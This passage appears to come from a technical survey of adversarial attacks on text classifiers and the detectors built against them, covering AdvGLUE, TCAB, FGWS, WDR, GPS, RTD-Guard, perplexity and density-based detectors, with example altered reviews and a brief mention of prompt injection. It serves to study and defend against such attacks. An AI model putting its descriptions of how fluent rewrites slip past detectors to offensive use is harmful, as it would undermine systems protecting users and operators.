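According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the adversarial texts either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators. The table doesn't support this claim, because the two automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of the candidates before anyone read them. Workers accepted 47% of the texts they read on SST-2 and 29% on MNLI.

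Those shares are still low. In a separate check on clean texts, individual workers gave the correct label to 89.2% of SST-2 sentences and 80.4% of MNLI pairs. If their mistakes were independent, about 91% of clean SST-2 sentences and 75% of MNLI pairs would pass steps 3 and 4. So the attacks did make many texts ambiguous or change their labels, but far fewer than 90% of them.

Typos again did the least damage. On SST-2, 78% of the typo-based TextBugger texts that reached the workers passed their review, compared with 48% for BERT-Attack, 37% for TextFooler and 35% for the particle swarm attack.

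A text can pass these checks and still read badly. In one QQP example, the particle swarm attack changed "influenced" to "infected", producing a question about which strangers "have infected your life the most". The workers still judged it equivalent to a question about who had influenced your life, presumably because they guessed what the writer meant.

AdvGLUE was very hard for the models of its time. ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary GLUE tasks but 41.69 on AdvGLUE. DeBERTa, the best model that Wang and colleagues tested, averaged 60.86 on AdvGLUE. On RTE, which has two possible labels, ELECTRA was right only 23.03% of the time, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Step 1 probably explains part of this, since it kept only texts that fooled several models, and ELECTRA may share their weaknesses. An AdvGLUE score therefore measures accuracy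 on an especially hard selection of texts rather than on the typical output of an attack.

### Scores of newer models

AdvGLUE's main successor, AdvGLUE++, covers six tasks and five attack algorithms, according to *Generalizing Trust* (2025). The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes AdvGLUE++ as a larger set aimed at newer language models.

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested more than 120 language models, including GPT-5, and measured adversarial robustness as the average score on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. Two models with the same base architecture scored 56.9 and 2.6 out of 100, and they attribute the lower score to a form of distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Guessing would normally score far higher than 2.6 on tasks with two or three possible labels, so the distilled model may often have failed to give a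 usable answer.

These scores are not comparable with ELECTRA's 41.69. AdvGLUE's main test set of 4,978 examples is hidden, and researchers must upload a model to get a score on it. Outsiders cannot upload GPT-5, so Deniz and colleagues almost certainly used the public development set, which has only 738 examples. That set has been online since 2021, so newer models' training data may include it. The scores also include AdvGLUE++, which did not exist when Wang and colleagues tested ELECTRA.

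Wrong labels could also hold the scores down. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) says the attacks in AdvGLUE++ "largely preserve" meaning, but they include TextFooler and the particle swarm attack, and AdvGLUE's human checkers rejected most of the SST-2 texts from both. If an attack changes the correct label and the benchmark keeps the old one, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If this were true of a fifth of the texts, a perfect model would score 80%. Without human checks of the texts that a strong model gets "wrong", no one can tell how many of the errors are in the labels.

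### Should a detector flag a text whose label has changed?

Asthana and colleagues define detection as finding any alteration, whether or not it changes the true label. They want to help operators learn who is attacking them and how, and an attack that ruins the text's meaning is still evidence of an attacker. Yoo and colleagues argue for discarding altered reviews whether or not they are correctly labelled, which also supports detecting every alteration.

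This position works only if the alteration leaves a trace in the text. An honest reviewer could write "the acting is enthusiastic", and a detector that sees only the text cannot tell that review from an altered one with the same wording, so it will either miss the attack or flag the honest reviewer. Missing the attack may not matter much, because someone who wants to post a fake positive review can write one from scratch, with no alteration to detect. In abuse detection, a user who rewrites an insult until it is no longer insulting has done what the moderators wanted. The position also implies that detectors should flag failed attacks, in which the text is altered but the victim model still classifies it correctly, although TCAB includes only successful attacks.

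The opposing argument is that a test set in which many texts have changed meaning rewards detectors for noticing clumsy edits. TCAB partly supports this. On SST-2, a BERT detector that used only the text averaged about 93% accuracy across clean and altered texts, so it missed at most about 14% of the altered ones. Human raters did not give the original label to about half of the altered SST-2 texts in their sample. The detector must therefore have flagged most of the texts that lost their original label, which suggests that few of them read as naturally as "the acting is enthusiastic".

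But this argument treats two separate faults as one. A text can lose its label without reading oddly, and it can read oddly without losing its label:

| | Label kept | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reads naturally | "Skip the films and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" | "the acting is enthusiastic" |
| Reads oddly | "the acting is aateurish" | "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" |

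The last phrase is TextFooler's version of "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". A detector that looks for odd wording can catch both texts in the bottom row. Removing every text whose label has changed would leave the typo in the test set, so the detector could still score well on clumsy edits. This filter would remove "the acting is enthusiastic", which no detector could reliably flag without also flagging unaltered reviews.

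Changed labels can therefore raise or lower a detector's score, and they can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a test set has 100 adversarial texts, and half of them have kept their labels. In this made-up example, detector A looks for signs that the victim has made a mistake, while detector B looks for odd wording:

| | Flagged, label kept (of 50) | Flagged, label changed (of 50) | Overall TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
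| Detector A | 45 | 10 | 55% |
| Detector B | 30 | 45 | 75% |

Detector B has the higher overall TPR, but it catches only 60% of the texts that really fooled the victim, while A catches 90%. A is the better choice for an operator who wants to prevent wrong labels, and B is better for one who wants to know about every attempted attack. A single TPR doesn't show this difference, so researchers should report the rate separately for texts that kept their labels.

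Stricter attacks can partly substitute for human checks, and the detector benchmark by Yoo and colleagues includes one, TF-adjusted, alongside TextFooler. However, TF-adjusted succeeds on far fewer texts, and these are probably ones that the victim model was already close to getting wrong. A difference in detection rates between the two attacks could therefore come from the original texts as well as from the quality of the edits. Comparing the attacks only on texts where both succeeded would remove this problem.

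Human checks are affordable for a test set of moderate size. Asthana and colleagues paid about $3,200 for their ratings, or roughly 57 cents per text. At that rate, checking all 1.5 million attacks in TCAB would cost more than $800,000. But about half of the sentiment texts kept their labels, so a researcher could find 1,000 that did by having people rate about 2,000, for a little over $1,100.

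## Detectors that alter the input and measure the model's reaction

A detector does not see the original text, so it cannot list the words that an attacker changed. Many detectors therefore alter the input themselves and measure how much the victim model's output changes. If a small alteration changes the output substantially, they flag the text.

A model is likely to react more strongly to changes in adversarial text than in ordinary text, for two reasons. Adversarial text often lies close to the decision boundary, where another change may push it back across. The wrong answer also tends to depend on the few words that the attack inserted, so hiding one of them can restore the original label even if the model was confident in the wrong one. A detector can alter almost any word if closeness to the boundary matters more, but it has to find the inserted words if the model's dependence on them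 matters more.

*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) tests the effect of replacing random words with an "unknown" token. The experiment used 1,000 AG News texts that a small network classified correctly, along with adversarial versions made with TextFooler. With 40% of the words replaced, the network still labelled more than 90% of the clean texts correctly, and it recovered the original label for about half of the adversarial texts. Detectors try to improve on this result by choosing the words more carefully or by testing many changes.

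### FGWS: replacing rare words

FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions) looks for attacks that insert rare words. Mozes and colleagues measured word frequency as the natural logarithm of a word's count in the victim model's training data. When the genetic attack targeted RoBERTa on IMDB, the average was 6.5 for the words it removed and 3.7 for the words it inserted, so a typical replacement was about 16 times rarer. On SST-2 the averages were 4.4 and 1.9. Excluding inserted words that never occurred in the training data raised the second average to 3.6, so those words accounted for much of the difference.

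Write φ(x) for the log frequency of a word x, and f(X)_y for the probability that the victim gives to label y for a text X. FGWS works as follows:

1. It marks every word in the text with φ(x) below a threshold δ.
2. For each marked word, it collects the WordNet synonyms and the nearest neighbours in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. Mozes and colleagues used six neighbours on IMDB and eight on SST-2.
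3. It replaces the marked word with the most frequent of these candidates, provided that the candidate is more frequent than the word itself. The result is a new text X′.
4. It queries the victim with both texts. If y is the victim's label for X, it flags X when f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ, where γ is a second threshold.

In one example, RoBERTa labelled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. The PWWS attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the label became negative with 56.3% confidence. The FGWS detector happened to restore both original words, and confidence in "negative" fell to 0.1%. The score is the size of that drop, about 0.56.

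FGWS also replaces rare words that no attacker inserted, but this lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on clean text by only 0.2 percentage points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2.

FGWS has no trained component, but its two thresholds, γ and δ, have to be set. Clean text is enough to set γ. For δ, Mozes and colleagues tried eleven values and compared how well each one detected adversarial texts made with a simple attack, which picks words at random and replaces each with its most damaging WordNet synonym. This tuning needs adversarial data, so Zhu and colleagues' classification of FGWS as a method that needs none is true only once it is running.

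### WDR: testing every word

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, test every word in the text instead of guessing which ones an attacker inserted. Their detector, WDR (word-level differential reaction), uses the victim's logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each label before turning them into probabilities. Let y* be the victim's label for the full text x, and let f(x∖xᵢ)_y be the logit for label y after an "unknown" token has replaced the word xᵢ. The score for that word is

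WDR(xᵢ) = f(x∖xᵢ)_{y*} − max over y ≠ y* of f(x∖xᵢ)_y.

The score measures how far the victim model's original label still leads the next-highest label when a word is hidden. A negative score means that hiding the word changed the label.

Mosca and colleagues give the scores for a negative film review and an adversarial version of it. The attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the victim model then labelled the review positive.

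| Hidden word | Score in the original | Score in the adversarial version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

With two labels, a lead of 4.02 corresponds to about 98% confidence, so the victim's output did not show that this text was close to the boundary. Yet hiding either inserted word flipped the label. Words that the attack had not changed also mattered more than before. Hiding "absolutely" reduced the lead by 0.03 in the original and by 3.23 in the adversarial version.

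WDR sorts the scores for a text, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length, and passes it to a classifier trained on clean and adversarial texts. The list contains neither the words nor the labels, so the same classifier works for tasks with any number of labels. Mosca and colleagues chose XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and trained it on 3,000 IMDB texts, half of them altered by PWWS. Five other types of classifier performed almost as well, which suggests that most of the information is in the scores themselves. A tool for explaining predictions showed that the first three scores in the sorted list had the most influence, which fits attacks that need to change only two or three words.

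The model reacts the same way to some clean texts. The label of a one-sentence review may depend on a single adjective, and hiding that adjective can flip the label. Mosca and colleagues give this as the reason WDR did worse on a dataset of short film reviews. WDR is also slow on long texts because it calls the victim model once for the full text and once more for each word, or about 160 times for a typical IMDB review.

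### GPS: measuring the shift inside the model

FGWS and WDR measure changes in the victim's output. Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), which Tuck and Verma presented for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, measures changes in the vectors inside the victim:

1. It runs the text T through the victim and averages the vectors that the last layer produces for the text's tokens. The result, e(T), represents the whole text.
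2. It ranks the words by gradient. The importance of word k is αₖ = Σ ‖∇ℓ‖₂, where ℓ is the loss for the label that the victim predicted and the sum adds up the length of the gradient for each token in the word.
3. It takes the K most important words and masks them one at a time. Each masked text gives a new average vector ẽₖ, and the sensitivity of the word is the cosine distance sₖ = 1 − cos(e(T), ẽₖ).
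4. It puts the values of sₖ and αₖ in the order of the words in the text, with zeros for the words it did not test. A BiLSTM, a small network that reads a sequence in both directions, then classifies the text as clean or adversarial.

Tuck and Verma set K to 20 and trained the BiLSTM on 5,000 texts for each combination of dataset, attack and victim, half of them adversarial. They averaged the sensitivities over three datasets, three attacks and two victims:

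| How GPS chose the words | Clean text | Adversarial text | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.93 |
| Attention rollout | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.91 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.014 | 0.027 | 1.84 |
| At random | 0.013 | 0.026 | 1.88 |

Attention rollout uses the weights with which the model combines information from different tokens, and Grad-SAM multiplies such weights by their gradients. A cosine distance of 0.014 is an angle of about 10 degrees, and 0.028 is about 14 degrees, so masking a word turns the text's vector noticeably further if the text is adversarial.

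Choosing words at random gives almost the same ratio as choosing them by gradient. Tuck and Verma state that the altered words are disproportionately sensitive, but these averages do not show it because they cover every tested word. Twenty random words make up nearly half of a typical AG News item, and so would include many of the altered words, but only about an eighth of a typical IMDB review. The more natural reading is that the whole adversarial text is unstable, as "absolutely" was in the WDR example.

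Against TextFooler on AG News, with RoBERTa as the victim, the finished detector was 88.7% accurate when it chose words by gradient and 77.5% accurate when it chose them at random. However, the random version also gives every chosen word an importance of 1, so the BiLSTM loses the gradient values as well as the better choice of words, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Tuck and Verma also compared detection accuracy with how highly each method ranked the words that the attack had changed. The rank correlation was 0.90 on AG News and 0.72 on Yelp, but only 0.26 on IMDB, which was not statistically significant. It was slightly negative for DeepWordBug's misspellings. Finding the altered words seems to help in some settings, but GPS can also work without finding them.

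GPS needs white-box access to the victim model. Tuck and Verma suggest that a substitute model could supply the gradients if the victim's are unavailable, but the operator would still need the victim's internal vectors for step 3. When GPS tests 20 words (K = 20), it runs the victim 21 times on each text and computes one gradient. Testing only five words preserved more than 98% of the performance obtained with 50, so six runs may be enough.

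### Random substitutes and votes

Wang and colleagues developed their experiment into a detector that makes 25 randomly altered copies of the text. In each copy, it replaces 60% of the words (80% on IMDB), leaving out very common ones, with random synonyms from WordNet or from counter-fitted word vectors. It adds up the victim's logits for each label across the copies. If the label with the highest total differs from the victim's label for the text itself, the detector flags the text and returns the winning label as a correction.

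The copies do not have to read well. In one example, TextFooler altered a news item about a flaw in web browsers so that the victim model labelled it world news with 54.2% confidence. One of the detector's copies contained the phrase "a security flaw that blue users at risk", with "blue" in place of "puts". The combined vote across the copies still gave the correct label, science and technology, with 93.6% confidence. Each random substitution adds its own errors, but these partly cancel out over many copies.

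The detector needs 26 calls per text and no training. Accuracy levelled off at about ten copies, so an operator could probably make fewer calls. Wang and colleagues did use adversarial texts in designing it, since they chose the 60% rate from tests on texts that TextFooler had altered. The detector outputs only yes or no, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms can't move a threshold and has to change the number of copies or the share of words replaced.

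*VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) compares the victim model's label for a text with its labels for altered versions. The detector needs neither probabilities nor training, so it suits a commercial service that returns only a label. However, it requires many calls to the model. Zhu and colleagues put the number at the number of words multiplied by the number of transformations, so ten substitutes for each word of a 40-word text would mean up to 400 calls. They left VoteTRANS out of their main comparison for this reason.

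### Masking words and refilling the gaps

Replacing words with an "unknown" token or a random synonym can make even a clean text look strange. MLMD, the detector in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), tries to avoid this by masking some of the words and using a masked language model to fill them in. It then passes the refilled text to the victim model, and a classifier labels the original text as adversarial or clean based on the difference in the victim's output.

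Zhang and colleagues base MLMD on the assumption that attacks push a text out of the "manifold" of normal text, the region that ordinary texts occupy among all possible inputs. A masked language model is trained on large amounts of ordinary text, so its replacements should move an adversarial text back into this region and change the victim model's answer. A clean text is already inside the region and should stay there. The assumption is weaker for attacks such as BAE, which also take their replacements from a masked language model.

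RTD-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues published in March 2026, uses a language model to find the suspicious words. The model is the discriminator from ELECTRA. During ELECTRA's training, a second model called the generator replaces some of the tokens in ordinary sentences, typically 15%, with plausible alternatives. The discriminator learns to identify the replacements, a task known as replaced-token detection. A word-replacement attack makes much the same kind of change, so RTD-Guard uses the discriminator as it is, with no further training:

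1. The discriminator estimates, for each token, the probability that it is a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It queries the victim with the text x and the masked text xᵐ. If c is the victim's label for x, the score is (f(x)_c − f(xᵐ)_c)².
4. It flags the text if the score exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3 in the victim's confidence.

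In one news item, TextFooler-style substitutions turned "fraud squad chief" into "hoax battalion leiter", and the victim model's label changed from science and technology to world news with 54% confidence. RTD-Guard masked most of the altered phrase, along with the harmless word "chief" elsewhere in the sentence. The model then labeled the item science and technology again, with 96% confidence. That left at most 4% for world news, so the score was at least 0.25.

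Zhu and colleagues argue that the discriminator is better for finding inserted words than ranking words by gradient. The attacker ranked the words by their effect on the correct label, but a detector has only the label that the victim model gives after the attack. In clean text, a gradient also picks out the words that carry the meaning, and masking several of those can change the label and cause a false alarm. The discriminator picks out words that do not fit their context, which in clean text are mostly names, rare words and connecting words. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, masking more words increased false alarms for GradMask, an earlier gradient-based detector, but not for RTD-Guard.

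They also tried deleting the suspicious tokens, replacing them with an "unknown" token, or refilling them with ELECTRA's generator. On AG News, all three worked about as well as masking. So refilling may matter less than the argument for MLMD implies, at least when the detector has already found the right words. It could still matter when a detector masks words at random.

RTD-Guard needs no adversarial texts for training, although Zhu and colleagues set its threshold on a validation set. It needs a discriminator for the language of the text, and most public ones belong to the ELECTRA family.

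### Detectors that use gradients and loss

A detector can also use gradients to estimate the victim's reaction without replacing any words. Shen and colleagues do this in TextShield, which computes the importance of each word to the predicted label in four ways:

- The plain gradient is the derivative of the victim's confidence with respect to the word's vector.
- Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive gradients, which support the prediction.
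- Layerwise relevance propagation compares the input with a neutral reference, such as a vector of zeros.
- Integrated gradients add up the gradient at many points between a vector of zeros and the word's actual vector.

Each set of values goes to its own LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in one direction, and a final layer combines the four results. Shen and colleagues trained this system on 2,000 adversarial texts per class and an equal number of clean texts. The adversarial texts came from attacks other than the one being tested.

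To repair a flagged text, TextShield marks each word whose importance R satisfies R > β(R_max − R_min) + R_min, where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest values in the text, and replaces it with its most frequent synonym. The best value of β was 0.4. With importance values between 0.1 and 0.6, for example, TextShield would replace every word above 0.3. (Shen and colleagues write that a higher β marks more words, but their formula implies the opposite.)

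A detector by Zheng and colleagues (2023), which Tuck and Verma use for comparison, measures the sharpness of the loss. It looks for the small shift δ in the input vectors that most increases the victim's loss for its own predicted label ŷ:

sharpness = max over small δ of L(x + δ, ŷ) − L(x, ŷ).

If a tiny shift in the input can make the loss rise steeply, the text lies in an unstable region and the detector flags it. Finding the shift that raises the loss most takes a series of gradient steps, so the method needs white-box access to the model. It compares the result with a fixed threshold and doesn't require training a classifier.

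UAPAD, another detector from 2023, also shifts the input vectors but uses the same shift for every text. This shift, called a universal perturbation, tends to change the victim's answer whatever the input. UAPAD computes it from the victim, without the original training data, and compares the victim's responses with and without the shift. The search for the shift runs only once, at the start, whereas the sharpness detector repeats its search for every text.

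### What each detector needs and costs

The table counts only calls to the victim model. The two columns of running times come from different texts and setups, so only times in the same column are comparable.

| Detector | Access to the victim | Use of adversarial texts | Victim runs per text | Time in Tuck and Verma | Time in Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | Probabilities, word counts from training data | Tuning the frequency threshold | 2 | – | 78.3 s |
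| WDR | Logits | Training the classifier | One per word, plus one | – | 384.1 s |
| GPS | Gradients, internal vectors | Training the BiLSTM | 21 with K = 20, plus one gradient | 28–249 s | – |
| Random substitution and vote | Logits, word counts from training data | Choosing the substitution rate | 26 | – | – |
| VoteTRANS | Labels | No training | Up to words × transformations | – | – |
| MLMD | Output scores | Depends on the final classifier | At least 2 | – | – |
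| RTD-Guard | Probabilities | No training | 2 | – | 35.3 s |
| TextShield | Gradients | Training the LSTMs | Four gradient methods, one with many steps | 111–233 s | – |
| Loss sharpness | Gradients | No training | One gradient per search step | 51–86 s | – |
| UAPAD | Gradients, input vectors | None to compute the shift | 2, after computing the shift | – | – |

Tuck and Verma timed the detectors on texts from BERT-Attack, with RoBERTa as the victim. The wide range for GPS comes partly from varying K between 5 and 50. Its fastest run took about a quarter as long as TextShield's fastest, but its slowest took longer than TextShield's slowest. In an appendix, they report that TextShield takes 5 to 10 times as long as GPS, which is hard to reconcile with these totals. They wrote their own version of TextShield because the official code was unavailable. Shen and colleagues report about 60 milliseconds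 for their detector, compared with 20 to 30 for an ordinary run of BERT.

Zhu and colleagues timed their detectors on 2,444 AG News texts. The victim alone took 8.9 seconds. WDR took 43 times as long, which is about what one would expect from one call per word, since the median AG News text has 44 tokens. FGWS and RTD-Guard both make two calls per text, but FGWS took more than twice as long as RTD-Guard, presumably because it looks up synonyms. Running the discriminator took about half of RTD-Guard's 35.3 seconds, and using the smallest version of ELECTRA reduced the total to 28.8 seconds. The number of calls may matter more than the time to an operator who pays a commercial service for each call, and FGWS and RTD-Guard would cost that operator the same.

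## Detectors that score the text or its internal representation

A detector can also judge a text without changing any of its words. Some of these detectors measure how unusual the text is, either in its wording or in the vectors the victim model computes from it. Others learn from examples what altered texts look like.

### Perplexity

To compute perplexity, the measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, a model such as GPT-2 reads from left to right and gives each token wᵢ a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

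PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ).

If the model gave every token a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The detector flags any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, and it needs neither the victim model nor any adversarial texts.

Suppose an attack replaces one word with another that is 1,000 times less likely under the language model, and the other probabilities stay the same. The perplexity of a 16-token SST-2 sentence then rises by 54%, but that of a 161-token IMDB review rises by only 4%. Clean reviews differ in perplexity by far more than 4%, so a long review stands out only if the attack inserts many unlikely words.

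Perplexity works best on attacks that garble many words. Colombo and colleagues tested it on attacks against BERT and averaged the results over SST-2, AG News and IMDB. The AUROC was 0.855 for DeepWordBug's misspellings and 0.802 for TextFooler's synonyms, but 0.684 for BAE, whose replacements come from a language model and so tend to be assigned high probability by another one. It was lowest, at 0.677, for the typo attack of Pruthi and colleagues, which also garbles words but makes very few edits.

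Dividing by n is essential because longer texts otherwise tend to score higher. A clean 200-token review with an average loss (−log p) of 4 per token would score 800, while an adversarial 100-token review with an average loss of 6 would score only 600. Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, multiplied the word probabilities together without correcting for length. Their detector was right 47% to 50% of the time on test sets with equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, so it did no better than guessing. Colombo and colleagues also print a formula without the division, but their AUROC for TextFooler almost equals the average of the figures that Yoo and colleagues report for perplexity on the same datasets (0.803), so their code probably did divide by length.

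### The loss of individual tokens

Averaging the loss over the whole text hides a short burst of strange words, such as the universal trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". A detector can look for the burst by checking the loss of each token or of a few tokens at a time. If an attacker puts three trigger tokens with a loss of 12 each in front of a 200-token review with an average loss of 4, the average over the whole text rises only to 4.1, but the average over the first five tokens is 8.8.

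Sultana and colleagues compared whole-text and windowed perplexity, using a window of five tokens and thresholds that flagged at most 1% of clean texts. One attack they tested, prompt injection, adds text telling a language model to ignore its task. On one spam dataset, whole-text perplexity missed 66.5% of the injections and windowed perplexity missed 7%. On hate speech, toxic comments and false political claims, windowed perplexity missed every injection. Clean tweets and comments often contain odd strings too, which presumably pushed the threshold too high.

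Scoring the text in windows doesn't help when every part of it is fluent. The windowed version missed at least 97.8% of the texts that the two Deceptor pipelines rewrote. For the same reason, it would probably miss a universal trigger made of natural-sounding words.

### Distance from a class of ordinary texts

A text can read well and still produce an unusual vector inside the victim model. In BERT and RoBERTa, the last layer represents a text as a vector z of 768 numbers. A density-based detector learns where the vectors of ordinary training texts lie and flags a new text if its vector falls in a region with few of them. Adversarial texts may well fall in such regions, because they often lie close to the decision boundary and most training texts do not. A clean text that is hard to classify may also fall there and cause a false alarm.

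The standard approach fits a Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) to the training texts of each class. The Gaussian for class c has a mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If c is the label that the victim predicts, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the text is

d²(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The inverse matrix Σ_c⁻¹ scales each deviation by how much variation is normal in that direction. Suppose there are two independent coordinates with variances of 4 and 0.01. A text 2 away from the mean in the first coordinate has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. A text 0.5 away in the second has a squared distance of 0.5²/0.01 = 25, so it is much more unusual despite being closer to the mean.

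Colombo and colleagues print the formula with Σ_c instead of its inverse. In this example, their version would score the first text 16 and the second 0.0025, which reverses the order. The Σ_c must be a misprint, since they also discuss the difficulty of inverting the matrix.

### Why the estimate fails in 768 dimensions

A covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has 295,296 distinct entries. Many of the coordinates carry nearly the same information, so the training vectors hardly vary in some directions. Yoo and colleagues found variances as small as about 10⁻¹², which become 10¹² in the inverse. A text that differs from the class mean by 0.001 in such a direction adds 0.001²/10⁻¹², or one million, to its squared distance, whereas the total for clean text would average 768 if the Gaussian fitted perfectly. A tiny error in the estimates can thus outweigh everything else in the score.

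Outliers among the training texts cause a separate problem. They lie far from the rest of their class, so including them shifts the mean and widens the bell curve until unusual texts no longer look unusual.

The plain Gaussian therefore gives erratic results. On Yelp reviews attacked with TextFooler, its AUROC was 0.963 with RoBERTa as the victim model but only 0.665 with BERT. It also did better with fewer dimensions. When Colombo and colleagues applied it to BERT's logits, of which there are only two or four in these tasks, the FPR at which it caught 90% of adversarial texts fell from 49.7% to 32.3%.

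### Robust density estimation

Yoo and colleagues address both problems in robust density estimation (RDE).

RDE first reduces the number of dimensions with kernel PCA. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most and drops the rest. Kernel PCA can also capture curved patterns because it works with the similarities between texts, which fall with distance as exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²) for some constant γ. RDE computes these similarities for 8,000 training texts and keeps the 100 directions that explain the most variation.

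To deal with outliers, RDE estimates the mean and covariance of each class with the minimum covariance determinant (MCD). MCD looks for the most tightly packed subset of h texts, meaning the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. There are too many subsets to check them all, so an iterative algorithm searches for a good one. By default, h is (N + P + 1)/2 for N texts in P dimensions, so with 4,000 texts and 100 dimensions, the estimate uses just over half of the texts.

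The effect is easiest to see in one dimension, where the determinant is the variance. The values 4, 5, 5, 6 and 30 have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 11.2, so a new value of 20 is less than one standard deviation from the mean. The four values with the smallest variance are 4, 5, 5 and 6. They have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, which puts 20 about 18 standard deviations from their mean.

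The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 10% as Yoo and colleagues added each step.

| Version | TextFooler on IMDB, BERT | PWWS on SST-2, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian | 86.3% | 33.1% |
| With kernel PCA | 96.3% | 53.1% |
| With kernel PCA and MCD (RDE) | 96.6% | 67.7% |

MCD made a large difference on the short SST-2 sentences and almost none on IMDB. On AG News, it sometimes lowered the TPR slightly. Replacing kernel PCA with ordinary PCA on IMDB gave a TPR of 89.5%, so reducing the dimensions achieved only about a third of the gain. Capturing curved patterns seems to matter more on IMDB than avoiding instability in the matrix inverse.

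Estimating RDE's parameters takes about 25 seconds. After that, RDE needs only one run of the victim model per text, which the operator has to do anyway to classify the text.

### LAROUSSE: counting the texts on one side of a cut

LAROUSSE, the detector by Colombo and colleagues, measures how deep a vector lies within the training vectors of the predicted class, without using the Gaussian or the covariance matrix. If a straight line cuts a cloud of points in two, a deep point, near the centre of the cloud, will usually be on a side with many other points, while a point at the edge will often be on a side with few.

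The halfspace-mass depth averages this over random cuts. In 768 dimensions a cut is a flat surface, and the region on either side of it is a halfspace. If P is the distribution of the training vectors and H is a random halfspace that contains z, then

D(z, P) = E_H[ P(H) ],

where P(H) is the share of training vectors in H. LAROUSSE flags a text if its depth is below a threshold.

No one can average over every possible cut, so LAROUSSE samples 10,000 of them for each class:

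1. It picks 32 training vectors and a direction at random, and projects the vectors onto that direction, which turns each one into a single number.
2. It places a cut at random within the middle half of the range of these numbers.
3. It records the share of the 32 vectors on each side.

LAROUSSE scores a new text by projecting its vector onto each direction, looking up the share of vectors on the text's side of the cut, and averaging the 10,000 shares. Suppose the projections in one direction run from 0 to 8, so the cut must fall between 2 and 6. If it falls at 3, with 8 of the 32 vectors below it, a text that projects to 5 gets 0.75 and a text that projects to 1 gets 0.25.

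A text that projects to −50 would also get 0.25, since only the side of the cut matters. One extreme coordinate can't dominate the score as it can with the Mahalanobis distance. The score also changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient. Scoring a text takes about 7.7 million multiplications, far fewer than running BERT requires. LAROUSSE has a threshold and three hyperparameters that are fixed in advance (the number of cuts, the sample size and the range for placing a cut), although Colombo and colleagues describe it as free of hyperparameters.

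In the LAROUSSE paper's benchmark, STAKEOUT, LAROUSSE did better than the Mahalanobis distance, with an average AUROC of 0.920 against 0.888 for BERT's last layer. The paper attributes the Mahalanobis detector to Yoo and colleagues but describes it with the ordinary mean and covariance, so it appears to lack both of RDE's improvements. The AUROCs in the table, which are for BERT and averaged over the same three datasets, support this reading.

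| Detector | Source | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian | Yoo and colleagues | 0.893 | 0.876 | 0.878 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Colombo and colleagues | 0.898 | 0.880 | 0.875 |
| LAROUSSE | Colombo and colleagues | 0.933 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| RDE | Yoo and colleagues | 0.941 | 0.924 | 0.916 |

The two Gaussian rows nearly match, and RDE is slightly ahead of LAROUSSE. The two papers sampled different texts, so differences this small are weak evidence. Still, the results give no reason to think that LAROUSSE improves on RDE.

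### Local dimension and distance to neighbours

Liu and colleagues adapted a method from image classification called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). It estimates how many dimensions the data seems to have around a given text, based on the distances r₁ to r_k from the text's vector to its k nearest neighbours:

LID = −( (1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ/r_k) )⁻¹.

If points are spread evenly along a line, one point might have neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives an estimate of 1.7. On a flat surface, the number of neighbours grows with the square of the distance, so they might be at 2, 2.8, 3.5 and 4, and the estimate doubles to 3.4. Only the ratios between the distances matter, so doubling all of them does not change the estimate. Earlier work on images had found unusually high estimates for adversarial inputs.

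Their detector computes one estimate for each of BERT's 12 layers and passes the 12 numbers to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights and adds its inputs.

Liu and colleagues also introduced MDRE, which measures the distance from an input text to the nearest training text with the same predicted label. It does this with vectors from four language models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART) and gives the four distances to a logistic regression.

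Both detectors learn from labelled adversarial texts. In each experiment, Liu and colleagues trained and tested the detector on the same attack. The table shows the detectors' accuracy; guessing would give 50%.

| Attack | LID, IMDB | MDRE, IMDB | LID, MultiNLI | MDRE, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 91.4% | 91.9% | 73.3% | 70.2% |
| Genetic word replacement | 84.1% | 75.6% | 58.5% | 63.2% |
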